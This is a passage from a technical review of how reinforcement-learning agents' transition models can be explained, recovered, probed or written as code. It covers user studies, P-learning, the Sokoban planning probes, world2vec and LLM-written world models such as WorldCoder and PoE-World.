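The researchers tested the images on people. Their agents had to make coffee in a modified version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game that resembles Minecraft. The recipes used odd ingredients, such as lava, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. The researchers trained four agents, each in a fixed world, and then altered each world so that the agent failed or wasted time.

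The researchers recruited 70 people online and randomly assigned 33 to a control group and 37 to a group that received explanations. Everyone watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it, including the moment when the agent left its best course. The explanation group also saw a generated image beside each snapshot. Participants then picked one of four objects and one of four phrases describing what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1-in-16 chance of being right.

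| What the researchers did | Correct, with generated images | Correct, control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% | 0.006 |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% | 0.00001 |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62% | 27% | 0.003 |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% | 0.0003 |
| All four | 65% | 27% | below 0.00001 |

The improvement was large in every scenario, but nearly three-quarters of the explanation group still got the non-essential object wrong. That group reported more satisfaction (p = 0.004) and a lower mental workload (p = 0.0001), and took about as long per scenario (3.6 minutes compared with 3.7).

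Trust also rose (p = 0.034), whereas Madumal's causal explanations had not changed it significantly. The increase may not be a good result, because participants had just watched four agents struggle with their tasks, and a clear error report may have made the agents seem more reliable than they were.

Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted the agents so that small changes would make them fail. This also made the explanations unusually easy to produce. If an agent is trained in only one kitchen, so is its reverse model, and the model's images closely resemble the room as it used to look. Participants could find the answer by comparing two pictures. For an agent trained in thousands of kitchens, there would be many possible earlier states, and one image might not show which difference mattered.

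The control group received no other explanation, so the study doesn't show whether the reverse model helped more than any extra picture would have, such as an ordinary screenshot saved during training. The participants also identified how someone had changed the environment. They didn't predict what the agent would do next or try to change its behaviour by rearranging the environment, which was the purpose of the method.

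### Does the choice depend on the prediction?

The three designs differ greatly in how closely they tie predictions to decisions. Lin's agent can't compute a value without its predictions. Yau's table is exactly consistent with the values, but the agent would act the same way without it. Singh's policy picks its action without using the reverse model, and DreamerV3 doesn't simulate futures when it acts. The generated image may therefore reflect the agent's training without having influenced the choice.

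Researchers can test whether an agent's decisions depend on its predictions by corrupting the predictions and checking whether the decisions change. *LiteNWM* (2026) describes such a test on a navigation system that predicts the results of several candidate paths and scores them. The researchers shuffled the actions given to the predictor but left the images, the paths and the scoring part's own description of each action unchanged. The system then chose differently in 63.75% of cases, averaged over three datasets, and its paths became less accurate, so its choices clearly depend on its predictions.

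### Does the prediction depend on the action?

Answering "why not the ramp?" also requires a model that correctly predicts what would happen if the agent took a different action. Agents learn mostly from actions they prefer, so their models get the least training data on the alternatives people ask about.

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, show how a model can stop using the action altogether. When an expert almost always does the same thing in a given state, the next state is predictable from the state alone:

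P(s'|s) = Σ P(s'|s,a) × π(a|s)

The sum is over the expert's possible actions. A model that learns the left-hand side fits the expert's records well. For example, if the delivery robot always took the long route in the rain, its model could predict "arrives by the long route" for any rainy day, whatever action someone enters.

Nam and colleagues changed the action while keeping the state fixed and measured how much the models' predictions changed. In four simulated tasks, the predictions changed less in places where the expert's goal left little choice of action, such as far from a block that the expert always approached. A small change isn't necessarily an error, since some actions do have little effect. But models trained on pushing the block also did badly when the task was to avoid it, although the new task required only familiar positions and movements. Giving the models exact positions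 instead of images fixed the failures in tasks that involved only moving through free space, but not in tasks that required handling objects.

Accuracy on recorded data reveals little about this problem, as *Does the Action Matter?* (Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo, 2026) found for driving. Its models predict how a street scene will look about half a second ahead, given the car's speed and rate of turn. They are scored out of 100 on how well the predicted regions for road, cars, people and so on overlap with the real ones. On the Cityscapes dataset, a model given no action scored 57.0. The best model scored 59.5 with the true action and 36.3 with an action from a different drive.

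A wrong action lowered the model's score by 23.2 points, so the model does use the action, although the true action raised the score by only 2.5. The gain was small because the recent past already reveals most of what the driver is about to do. On a second dataset, BDD100K, the gain was 0.6 points and the loss was 7.0. To check the test itself, the researchers trained a model on shuffled actions in a synthetic world, so that it had to learn to ignore them. Its score changed by at most 0.02 points when they changed the action.

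Part of the drop in score may come from impossible combinations, such as a high speed straight after a standstill. Replacing the action with the average from training avoids most extreme values, and it still lowered the score by 17.1 points on Cityscapes. But the test measures only how strongly predictions depend on the action, and they would also depend on it strongly in a model that turned the scene too far.

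Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, compared the size and direction of the response with the truth. They ran a simulator twice from the same state, changing the first action slightly the second time, and did the same with the learned model:

error = |predicted change − true change| / |true change|

A perfect model scores 0, and one that ignores the altered action scores 1. If the new action really moves a cube 2 centimetres further and the model predicts 5, the error is 1.5, which is worse than predicting no difference. Gaggar and colleagues retrained the transition part of TD-MPC2, an existing robot agent, on three kinds of data and tested it on pushing a cube and inserting a peg. These are the errors five steps ahead:

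| Training data (100,000 steps each) | Pushing a cube | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| Demonstrations with random noise in the actions | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Even coverage of the workspace | 2.28 | 1.53 |
| Lowest error the measuring method allows | 0.37 | 0.19 |

Adding noise to the expert's actions helped because the training data then included the results of slightly different actions, but the benefit wasn't uniform. When predicting one step ahead in the pushing task, the model trained with noise scored 1.31 and the one trained on plain demonstrations scored 0.76. By ten steps, no model on either task did clearly better than a prediction that ignored the change.

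Ordinary accuracy could again hide the difference. For one-step predictions in the peg task, the two models trained on demonstrations had the same average error in predicting the state, but their errors in predicting the effect of a changed action were 0.89 and 0.65. Gaggar and colleagues present these as initial results. The test needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state, and they haven't yet established how its score relates to good planning.

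The two tests show that a plausible picture of an alternative future needs to be checked separately. Neither used DreamerV3 or a reverse model, so they don't show that the coffee images were wrong.

Even a model that responds perfectly to changes in action forecasts a new attempt instead of reproducing the chance events of a past one, as *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out for driving models. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) suggests correcting for this by adding the predicted effect of changing the action to the outcome that occurred. Suppose a model predicts that a boat will end up 10 metres east on one heading and 4 metres east on another. The boat takes the first heading but ends up 13 metres east because of an unseen current. The corrected estimate for the second heading is 13 + (4 − 10) = 7 metres east.

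This assumes that changing the action shifts the outcome by about the same amount every time, which is reasonable for a drifting boat but not for a fall. The delivery robot's risk of falling is 0.1 at normal speed and 0.04 at half speed. When it falls at normal speed, the same sum gives 1 + (0.04 − 0.1) = 0.94, a 94% chance that it would also have fallen at half speed. Given those risks, the chance can be at most 0.04 / 0.1, or 40%.

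## Finding the transition model inside a trained network, 2022 to 2026

An agent without a readable transition model may still have learned how its environment works. Some researchers try to recover this knowledge from the agent's choices or action values alone, while others look for it in the network's internal activity.

### Recovering probabilities from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent's choices determine the transition probabilities of its environment if the agent is good enough at a wide range of goals. A goal can have several steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and it can offer alternatives. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

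- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities stay the same over time.
- The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other.
- The agent always makes the same choice when it has the same history and goal.
- For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The choices then give an estimate of each probability P(s'|s,a), written P below, with

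|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate gets better as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals.

To get the estimate, a questioner offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose the delivery robot has a green light and a red light, and someone always brings it back to the loading bay. The questioner gives it an either-or goal: turn on the green light and then fall at most k times in 100 trips over the ramp, or turn on the red light and then fall more than k times. The robot must choose a light before it sets off, so the questioner learns its choice without waiting for the trips.

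With a true risk of 0.1, the chance of at most 9 falls is 45% and the chance of at most 10 is 58%. A perfect agent therefore chooses red for every k up to 9 and green from 10 onwards, which gives an estimated risk of (10 − 0.5) / 100 = 0.095. In the theorem, 100 trips correspond to a goal of 201 steps, so the error is at most 0.03 for a perfect agent and about 0.042 for one that succeeds half as often as a perfect agent.

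The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the risk of a fall were 0.001, the same 100 trips would allow an error of about 0.003, three times the risk. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard without learning about a rare danger. Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent that is good only at immediate goals do not limit what the probabilities could be. For example, if two routes carried the same risk, either choice would be optimal, however large or small that risk was.

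They tried a simpler version of the questions in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell from 0.171 for agents with 500 steps of experience and short goals to 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps and long goals. The method worked to some extent even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated its assumptions. But if the average covers all 20 possible next states, as the paper's description implies, estimating every transition probability as 0 would give an error of only 0.05. The agents also planned with an explicit learned model, hidden from the questioner, so the test shows that questions can recover an existing model, not that a model-free network contains one.

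An agent with a false model is a harder case. The delivery robot that puts the risk at 0.01 would switch to green at k = 1, because it computes a 74% chance of at most one fall. The true chance is about 0.03%, so this robot is far from competent and the theorem guarantees nothing about the real ramp. Richens and colleagues offer a variant for such agents, in which the same questions recover the agent's own model, mistakes included, if its choices are nearly optimal according to that model. A faithful explanation has to reflect the agent's own model, but the variant assumes that the agent has one.

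### Solving the Bellman equation for the model

Action values contain more information than choices. The Bellman equation is normally used to compute action values from the transition probabilities and rewards. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) instead hold the values, policy and rewards fixed and solve for the probabilities. Their method, P-learning, starts with a guess at the probabilities and adjusts it until the two sides of the equation agree as closely as possible.

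For the delivery robot, one value is enough to determine the risk. The ramp is worth 10 − 60p at a risk of p, so a value of 4 implies a risk of 0.1 and a value of 9.4 implies a risk of 0.01.

If the robot might also turn back halfway and earn nothing, a value of 4 still fits a 10% risk of falling and no turning back, but it also fits a 60% chance of turning back and no falls, because 0.4 × 10 = 4. Values learned for a second task can show which is right. If that task pays 1 only for turning back, and the ramp is worth 0 in it, then the robot never turns back and its risk of falling must be 10%.

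Letcher and colleagues work out how many goals different environments need. When an action has N possible results and the researcher knows what they are, N − 1 goals are enough for almost any choice of rewards. If any state might follow any other, the environment needs as many goals as it has states. A deterministic environment with finitely many states usually needs one goal, because each action value then matches a single next state. One goal is not enough when states tie in value, as two junctions did in Yau's counterexample. Adding a small random amount to each reward breaks such ties.

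This method requires access to the agent's values, but it needs far fewer goals than the betting procedure. Letcher and colleagues calculate that Richens's guarantee requires the agent to be competent at a number of goals equal to the goal depth times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 20 states, five actions and a depth of 100, that is 200,000 goals, compared with 20 for P-learning.

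In one experiment, an agent learned to bring the fingertip of a simulated two-jointed arm to any of four points. Its action values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the transition model extracted from them had an error of 0.00012. Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These policies were nearly optimal for three goals that the agent had never trained on. One of these was to reach a certain speed, whereas all the original goals concerned position. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward contained more accurate models.

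In another experiment, one agent learned to drive a car to certain positions on a hill and another learned to reach certain speeds. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues conclude that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. The models might also share errors because the same method was used to extract both.

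P-learning also assumes that the agent's rewards are known. If the robot's value of 9.4 came from a wrong reward instead of a wrong risk, the method would still report a risk of 0.01, wrongly attributing the error to the risk.

### Why a recoverable model may not be used or readable

Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. For example, a robot might use Q-learning to learn a separate table of action values for each of many goals. Someone could calculate the risk of a fall from those tables, but the robot only looks up the action with the highest value for its current goal. An explanation that the robot avoided a ramp because it predicted a 10% risk of falling would describe a calculation the robot never made.

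A recovered model can still be hard to read. For 20 states and five actions, it is a list of 2,000 probabilities, and for the robot arm, it is a fitted function of angles and speeds. In both cases, the researchers supplied the description of the state. Richens and colleagues add that transition probabilities don't determine which of two variables influences the other within the same step, so even a perfectly recovered model may not be enough to answer a causal question.

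### Probes and interventions

Researchers often study what a network computes with a probe, a small model that predicts some fact about the world from the network's internal activity. They freeze the network, record its activity in many states, train the probe on some of the records and test it on the rest. If a probe can predict from the delivery robot's activity whether the ramp is wet, the activity contains that information. But the robot might not use it, or the probe might be computing the answer from image data that the network merely passed along. Richens and colleagues point out that this can make it unclear whether a model of the world is in the agent, the probe or both.

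Probing results can depend on the type of probe. LeWM is a latent world model that learns from images and actions to predict its encoding of the next image, without using rewards or reconstructing images. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) compares it with a variant that learns to predict the results of action sequences of different lengths. On a block-pushing task, a linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums, recovered the block's angle more accurately from LeWM, while a nonlinear probe did so more accurately from the variant.

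A probe's score also depends on how much data it is trained on. In *PhyLatent* (2026), a linear probe trained on 1% of the available data explained 27% of the variation in the physical state from LeWM's code and 61% from PhyLatent's. With all the data, the figures were 74% and 87%. PhyLatent had also been trained on related physical quantities, so its researchers treat the score as a measure of how easily a probe can decode the state, not as independent proof of a better model.

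A probe can also miss errors in the dynamics. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, planned with an exact simulator of a cart and pole and then added noise to its transitions. The reward fell, but the probes still recovered the state perfectly because the noise did not affect the encoding.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information that a probe finds in its activity. Researchers change the activity so that the probe's output switches, for example from "dry" to "wet", and then observe the network's behavior. If the delivery robot now takes the long route, its choice depends on the activity they changed.

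Interventions can also redirect a model's predictions. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, studied a recurrent network that predicted the motion of two objects and stored its state as 192 numbers. They edited that state once, as if an object had a different velocity, and let the network run on its own for 12 steps. Editing the state along only four directions was enough to make the network's predictions follow the changed motion.

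In *Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026), the same researchers found that the edit moved out of those four directions almost immediately, so the directions can't simply be labeled "velocity". After one step, only 0.8% to 13.7% of the edit's squared size still lay in them. When the researchers used the network's own equations to carry the four directions forward, the new directions captured 86.9% to 97.4%, and they still captured at least 87.8% after 12 steps. Anyone interpreting the network would therefore have to recalculate the directions at every step, and they would differ between trajectories.

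### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a good game for studying hidden planning because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. One type of recurrent network, called DRC, learns by model-free training but plays Sokoban about as well as agents with explicit models.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed a DRC agent for concepts useful in planning. Such a probe might use the network's activity for each square to predict which way the agent will next push a box off that square. Together, these predictions would show the box's planned route. Bush and colleagues report that the agent forms such plans internally. When they altered the representations of these concepts, the agent's behaviour changed as it should if the agent were using them to plan. They describe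 this as the first evidence from inside a network, rather than from behaviour, that model-free agents can learn to plan.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) then investigated the mechanism. A DRC network uses small filters called kernels to combine information from neighbouring squares. The paper studies these kernels and how activity develops over time, and describes how some parts of the network hold a path and certain kernels extend it.

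Such a plan can help explain faithfully what the agent is about to do, because the interventions link it to the agent's choices, but it isn't a complete transition model. The kernels must reflect some rules of the game, such as walls stopping boxes, to extend a path sensibly, but those rules are spread over numerical weights. The plan also shows the pushes the agent has chosen, so a person couldn't use it to find out what would have happened after a push the agent never considered.

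### Where the models in MuZero and Dreamer fail

MuZero has a transition model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that MuZero's training pushes this model towards correct values for the policy that collects the data. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that the model generally can't evaluate other policies accurately, and that its errors grow as those policies differ more from the one that collected the data.

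These errors prevented effective planning from scratch. In normal play, MuZero's learned policy guides the search, and the researchers found that this keeps it in areas where the model is more accurate. The model is therefore least reliable for the rarely chosen moves that people are likely to ask about. The researchers speculate that the model may help mainly by improving how the network represents values and policies.

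Dreamer's recurrent model has to store information about parts of the environment that are no longer in view. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) uses probes to test how well the positions of walls and objects can be recovered from this memory and from those of similar models. The probes were more accurate on all of these models than on one without memory, but never perfect. For the walls of a 15 × 15 maze, the improvement was very small.

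Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, LeWM and TD-MPC2 on three very simple tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with an arm. They call a latent model "faithful" if it gives different states different codes and its predicted next code matches the code for the state the environment actually moves to. "Faithful" here means true to the environment, not to the agent's reasons.

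The researchers test a model's predictions by giving it the start of an episode and the recorded actions, and having it predict the later codes without seeing any more images. They compare the predicted codes with those the model's encoder computes from the real images, and a perfect match scores 100%. The codes would be easy to predict if the model gave every state the same one, so they also use probes to check that the code contains the state.

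DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. In the cart-and-pole task, all three models, when trained on images, strayed from the true path within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. The probes helped to locate the problem, as they generally recovered position more accurately than velocity, which a single image does not show. Position errors were mostly between 0% and 7% of those of a probe trained on shuffled data, while velocity errors ranged from 3% to 22%.

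The test episodes used random actions, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 had learned from their own behaviour, so some of the error may come from unfamiliar states. The error still matters to someone who wants to know what would happen if the agent behaved differently. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that these agents may rely on shortcuts that work for one task, or that their policy and value networks contain predictive information that makes up for the faulty model. P-learning could help test the second suggestion for agents with suitable action values.

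### Training a network so that its dynamics can be recovered

Instead of searching for good dynamics after training, researchers can train for them. Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, use an encoder that turns three successive images into a code z, so that the code can include velocities. A second network, f, predicts how fast the code is changing:

next z = z + Δt × f(z, action)

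where Δt is the time between steps. During training, the model predicts up to 40 steps ahead and compares each prediction with the code of the real images. Small errors that would build up over a long rollout therefore count against it. A further term prevents the encoder from giving every image the same code.

The table compares the better of two versions of world2vec with the other models. The prediction score is the one Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider proposed, measured one second ahead. Agreement measures how closely the codes from separate training runs match after rescaling and mixing their numbers. The maximum reward is 1,000.

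| | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWM | world2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 17 million | 5 million | 18 million | 0.3 million |
| Prediction score | 52.3% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Agreement between runs | 43.4% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 95.5% |
| Reward, pendulum | 668 | 911 | 5 | 826 |
| Reward, arm | 792 | 744 | 69 | 895 |
| Reward, cart and pole | 899 | 894 | 171 | 232 |

The prediction test somewhat favours world2vec, because world2vec trained on random actions like those in the test and was trained directly for this kind of prediction. A fairer comparison is with small models that the same researchers trained on the same data to predict only one step ahead. Those scored 37% to 51%. The gap between world2vec and DreamerV3 was much smaller on another measure, picking the correct future code from a set that included 512 wrong ones. World2vec was right 70.7% of the time and DreamerV3 52.7%.

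The cart and pole results show that an accurate model doesn't guarantee good control. The world2vec planner received no rewards and searched for actions that would bring the code close to that of a goal image, so its low score may be due to the planner or the goal as much as to the model. LeWM's codes were the most consistent between runs, but its predictions scored zero, so a model can learn consistent codes without learning useful dynamics.

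Schmidt and colleagues can make the dynamics readable by replacing the network f with a weighted sum of simple terms, such as z₁, z₁² and z₁z₂. Training pushes most of the weights to zero, leaving a short equation. They report accurate results across 71 attractors, systems whose motion settles into a characteristic pattern. But the control results in the table come from the neural version, so they don't show that an agent can plan well with the readable equations.

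Even a correct equation can be awkward to read if the code mixes physical variables. Suppose a cart has position x and speed v, and a push u changes its speed directly. Its dynamics are simple:

rate of change of x = v

rate of change of v = u

A network might instead learn the codes z₁ = x + v and z₂ = x − v, which contain exactly the same information. The equations then become

rate of change of z₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/2 + u

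rate of change of z₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/2 − u

The two codes are equally accurate, but neither is a quantity a person would recognise. Someone who can measure the cart's position and speed could undo the mixing. Without those measurements, agreement between training runs isn't enough to work out what the numbers mean.

### Sparse codes that mark changes in the dynamics

The way an object moves often changes abruptly, such as when a gripper touches it. In *LpWM*, Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) trained a latent model to use sparse codes, in which many of the numbers are exactly zero. A reader can then examine which units are active as well as how strongly.

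The argument for LpWM starts from an extreme case, a code with one unit for each small region of the state space and only one unit active at a time. The next active unit depends only on the present one and the action, so the model amounts to a transition table. Such tables grow quickly as variables are added. With six variables, halving the error takes 2⁶ = 64 times as many units. LpWM therefore allows several units to be active at once, so that they can represent a state together.

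In one test, the dynamics differed between zones of a simple two-dimensional world. The set of active units identified the zone as accurately as the full code, while the strength of their activity identified the agent's position better. The active set also changed at the borders when the images did not show the zones, so the model must have detected the difference from the way things moved.

Sparse codes also made prediction easier on the block-pushing task. With moderately simple predictors, LpWM's planning success was 24 to 57 percentage points higher than LeWM's for one type of predictor and 36 to 45 points higher for another. The two models did about equally well with the most powerful predictors, and both failed with the simplest linear predictor.

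The units didn't always mark the changes a reader would care about. When a robot gripper moved a cube, changes in the active set at first correlated strongly with the gripper's own motion (0.87) and almost not at all with whether it was touching the cube (0.05). Kuang and colleagues added a training term based on the overlap between the active sets at successive moments. The correlation with the gripper's motion fell to 0.40, the correlation with contact rose to 0.61, and the correlation with the cube's motion rose from 0.26 to 0.80. Planning success stayed the same, so it could not be used to tell which version had the more readable code.

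## Transition models written as computer programs, 2024 to 2026

A code world model is a transition model written as a computer program. A planner can run the program, researchers can test it against records of what happened, and anyone who knows the programming language can read it.

Finding the right program used to be difficult because there are far too many to try, so early systems searched only within small languages built for one kind of problem. Around 2024, researchers began using large language models, which had learned from enough text and code to write plausible programs in a general-purpose language such as Python.

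### EMPA and the rules of simple video games

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) presents EMPA, an agent that learns a video game by inferring its rules. EMPA writes the rules in a subset of an existing language for describing simple games. A description covers the kinds of objects, how they move, what happens when objects of two kinds touch, and when the game is won or lost. For example, one rule might be that the player can't pass a door without a key. Each rule applies to every object of a given kind, as do the relational rules of Pasula and colleagues.

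With ten kinds of objects, the language allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ descriptions. EMPA scores them by Bayes' rule:

P(rules | what happened) ∝ P(what happened | rules) × P(rules)

It treats all descriptions as equally likely at first, so the score depends only on how well each one predicts the game. Suppose a blue block moves one square to the right three times in a row. Under a description in which blue blocks always move right, the probability of this is 1. Under one in which they stay put or move in one of four directions, all with equal probability, it is (1/5)³ = 0.008. The first description is therefore 125 times as likely as the second.

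EMPA plans by simulating the game under the most probable rules. To learn more, it plans how to bring together kinds of objects it has not yet seen touch. When the researchers replaced this planned exploration with random exploration, EMPA failed at many games that require a long sequence of steps, such as fetching a key and then opening a door.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, each played by 20 people. They measured efficiency by combining the share of levels won with the number of steps taken. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human average on 79 games. DDQN, a model-free method, was less than a hundredth as efficient as people on 67 games. But EMPA received a list of the objects and their positions, and it searched within the language used to write the games. Tsividis and colleagues leave open how well the approach would work in environments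 that its language fits less closely.

### WorldCoder writes, tests and repairs a program

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, dropped the special language. Their agent uses GPT-4 to write its model in Python. The state is a list of objects with named fields, such as a door that is open or closed, and the environment must be deterministic. The agent works in a loop:

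1. It takes at least ten actions at random and records the results.
2. GPT-4 reads a sample of the records and writes two functions, one that predicts the next state and one that predicts the reward.
3. The agent runs both functions on all its records. If any prediction is wrong, it shows GPT-4 some of the failures and asks for a repair.
4. It checks that, according to the functions, some sequence of actions leads to a reward. If none does, it asks for another revision.
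5. A planner uses the functions to choose an action, though one action in 20 is random. The agent records the result and returns to step 3.

GPT-4 may produce many versions, so a separate procedure selects which one to repair next. It favours versions that fit more of the records and versions that have had few repairs.

Suppose the delivery robot has learned this function for driving along a corridor:

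```
def next_state(state, action):
    if action == "forward" and state["ahead"] != "wall":
        state["position"] = state["position"] + 1
    return state
```

The function fits every record from open corridors. Then the robot, at position 4, drives forward against a closed door and stays at position 4, but the function predicts 5. The language model can repair the function by changing the condition so that closed doors block the robot as walls do. It could also add a line that stops the robot whenever it is at position 4. Both repairs fit all the records, and the test can't distinguish them until the robot reaches another door or finds this one open. A person reading the code would immediately see that the second repair is wrong.

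### Preferring programs that promise a reward

Step 4 makes the agent optimistic. Early on, many programs fit the records, and in some of them the agent can never get a reward. An agent that planned with one of those would have no reason to go anywhere. If its goal is to open a door with a key it has never touched, step 4 might lead it to a program that gives a reward for touching the key. That reward may not exist, but the agent makes progress by pursuing it.

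As with the Rmax algorithm, the agent either succeeds or learns something, because a failed plan gives it a record that its program can't explain. Tang and colleagues prove in an appendix that in a deterministic world plans can fail only a limited number of times, so the agent needs at most

number of states × (K + 1)

actions. K is the size of the largest set of observations in which each one rules out some program that fits all the others. With 50 states and K = 3, the limit is 200 actions. The proof assumes a perfect planner and that the correct program is among those the agent can write. The main text gives a tighter limit, which replaces the number of states with the longest of the shortest routes between two states, but the appendix doesn't prove it.

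One example of this process is a small grid world where the agent has to unlock a door and pick up a box. The agent first assumed it could walk through the locked door. Next it assumed it had to stand on the key to pick it up, but the key blocked its way. It then guessed correctly that it could pick up an object in front of it. Finally it tried to pick up the box while holding the key, failed, and learned to drop the key first. It needed no more than 100 actions. Without the optimism rule it never succeeded, and PPO, a standard model-free method, had not learned the task after 300 million actions.

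In Sokoban, WorldCoder built its model in the first 50 actions, while deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. WorldCoder's model also worked on levels with more boxes, although the planner couldn't solve very hard ones. Learning cost about $15 in calls to GPT-4, and after that the agent could play without further calls.

Although GPT-4 almost certainly knew Sokoban already, an agent that asked it to choose each move solved only about 15% of basic levels. Tang and colleagues also added a pair of teleporters to the game, which stop working when a box blocks them. WorldCoder learned this rule too and used the teleporters to finish levels faster. In AlfWorld, a simulated household, WorldCoder wrote more than 250 lines of code and typically completed a task in its first episode.

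### Searching through a tree of programs

WorldCoder writes one program at the start and then keeps repairing whole programs. Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, used Monte Carlo tree search to explore more varied programs. In their method, GIF-MCTS, each point in the tree holds a complete program, with its opening lines fixed and the rest provisional. The search picks a promising or little-explored point and asks the language model to do one of three things:

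- **Generate:** keep the opening lines and write a new ending.
- **Improve:** look at one wrong prediction, explain the mistake and rewrite the program.
- **Fix:** repair a program that crashes.

A program that crashes scores zero, so an ordinary search would abandon it even if it needed only a small correction. GIF-MCTS gives it a temporary score while the language model tries up to three times to fix it.

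Dainese and colleagues tested the method on 18 standard environments. The language model received a written description of each environment and, in most cases, records of ten episodes, five of random play and five of mediocre play. Accuracy is the average of three scores, for predicting the next state, the reward and whether the episode is over. For return, 0 means the planner did no better than random actions, and 1 means it did as well as the same planner using the real environment.

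| | Accuracy, separate actions | Return, separate actions | Accuracy, continuous actions | Return, continuous actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GIF-MCTS | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3, WorldCoder | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GIF-MCTS | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, WorldCoder | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The WorldCoder rows come from the researchers' own version of the first published WorldCoder procedure. GPT-4 Turbo had one run per environment and ten calls per program, while Llama 3 had three runs and 50 calls, so GPT-4 Turbo's small lead with discrete actions may be due to chance.

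The continuous tasks are mostly simulated robots, and the programs modelled them badly. A program that correctly predicted only that the episode wasn't over yet would score close to 0.33. Dainese and colleagues suggest letting the programs call a physics simulator, so that an engine handles the mechanics, as in Scholz and colleagues' 2014 work.

In a separate test, GPT-4 Turbo had to write a program that modeled a grid world, using a manual about monsters and the weapons that defeat them. With 50 calls to the language model, the program made no errors, and the planner did as well with it as with the real game. With ten calls, the program's accuracy was 0.71 and the planner's return was only 0.31.

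### When the same action has different results

Like DOORMAX, both methods assume a deterministic world, so they can't learn the delivery robot's risk of falling on the ramp. WorldCoder would keep revising its program indefinitely, because no deterministic function can fit records of both crossings and falls.

Both methods also produce a single program, which becomes harder to find as the world becomes more complicated. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, tackled both problems by combining hundreds of small programs:

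P(next state | history, action) = (1/Z) × Π pₖ(next state | history, action)^θₖ

Here pₖ is the prediction of program k, θₖ is its weight, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The system calculates this separately for each attribute of each object, such as horizontal speed.

The language model writes ordinary Python functions without probabilities, because Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that this worked much better than asking for probabilistic ones. If a function sets an attribute to a value, the system gives that value most of the probability and spreads a little over the alternatives. If a function doesn't set the attribute, the system gives every value the same probability, so the function doesn't affect the result. The system then finds the weights that make the records most likely and discards programs with very low weights.

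Suppose the delivery robot has two such programs. In the first, a robot that drives onto the ramp gets across. In the second, a robot that drives onto a wet ramp falls. Each gives its own outcome a probability of 0.9 and the other outcome 0.1. With weights of 1.34 and 0.95, the calculation for a wet ramp is

crossing: 0.9^1.34 × 0.1^0.95 = 0.097

falling: 0.1^1.34 × 0.9^0.95 = 0.041

The risk of a fall is therefore 0.041 / (0.097 + 0.041), or about 30%. On a dry ramp, only the first program influences the prediction, and the risk is 5%. Both figures match the robot's records, but neither appears in the code. Someone who read only the first program would conclude that the robot always gets across.

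Even with hundreds of programs, PoE-World can't reproduce a video game exactly. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, it predicts a general downward path for a falling player instead of the exact landing. It therefore also learns constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes.

### What the small programs achieved

Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave PoE-World and WorldCoder a demonstration of less than a minute for each of two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, followed by at most 3,000 steps of practice. In Pong, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and a game ends when either side reaches 21 points. In Montezuma's Revenge, the score stays at zero until the player reaches a key. The altered versions of these games rearranged familiar objects, and neither agent saw a demonstration of the altered versions.

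| | Pong | Pong with three balls and three opponents | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

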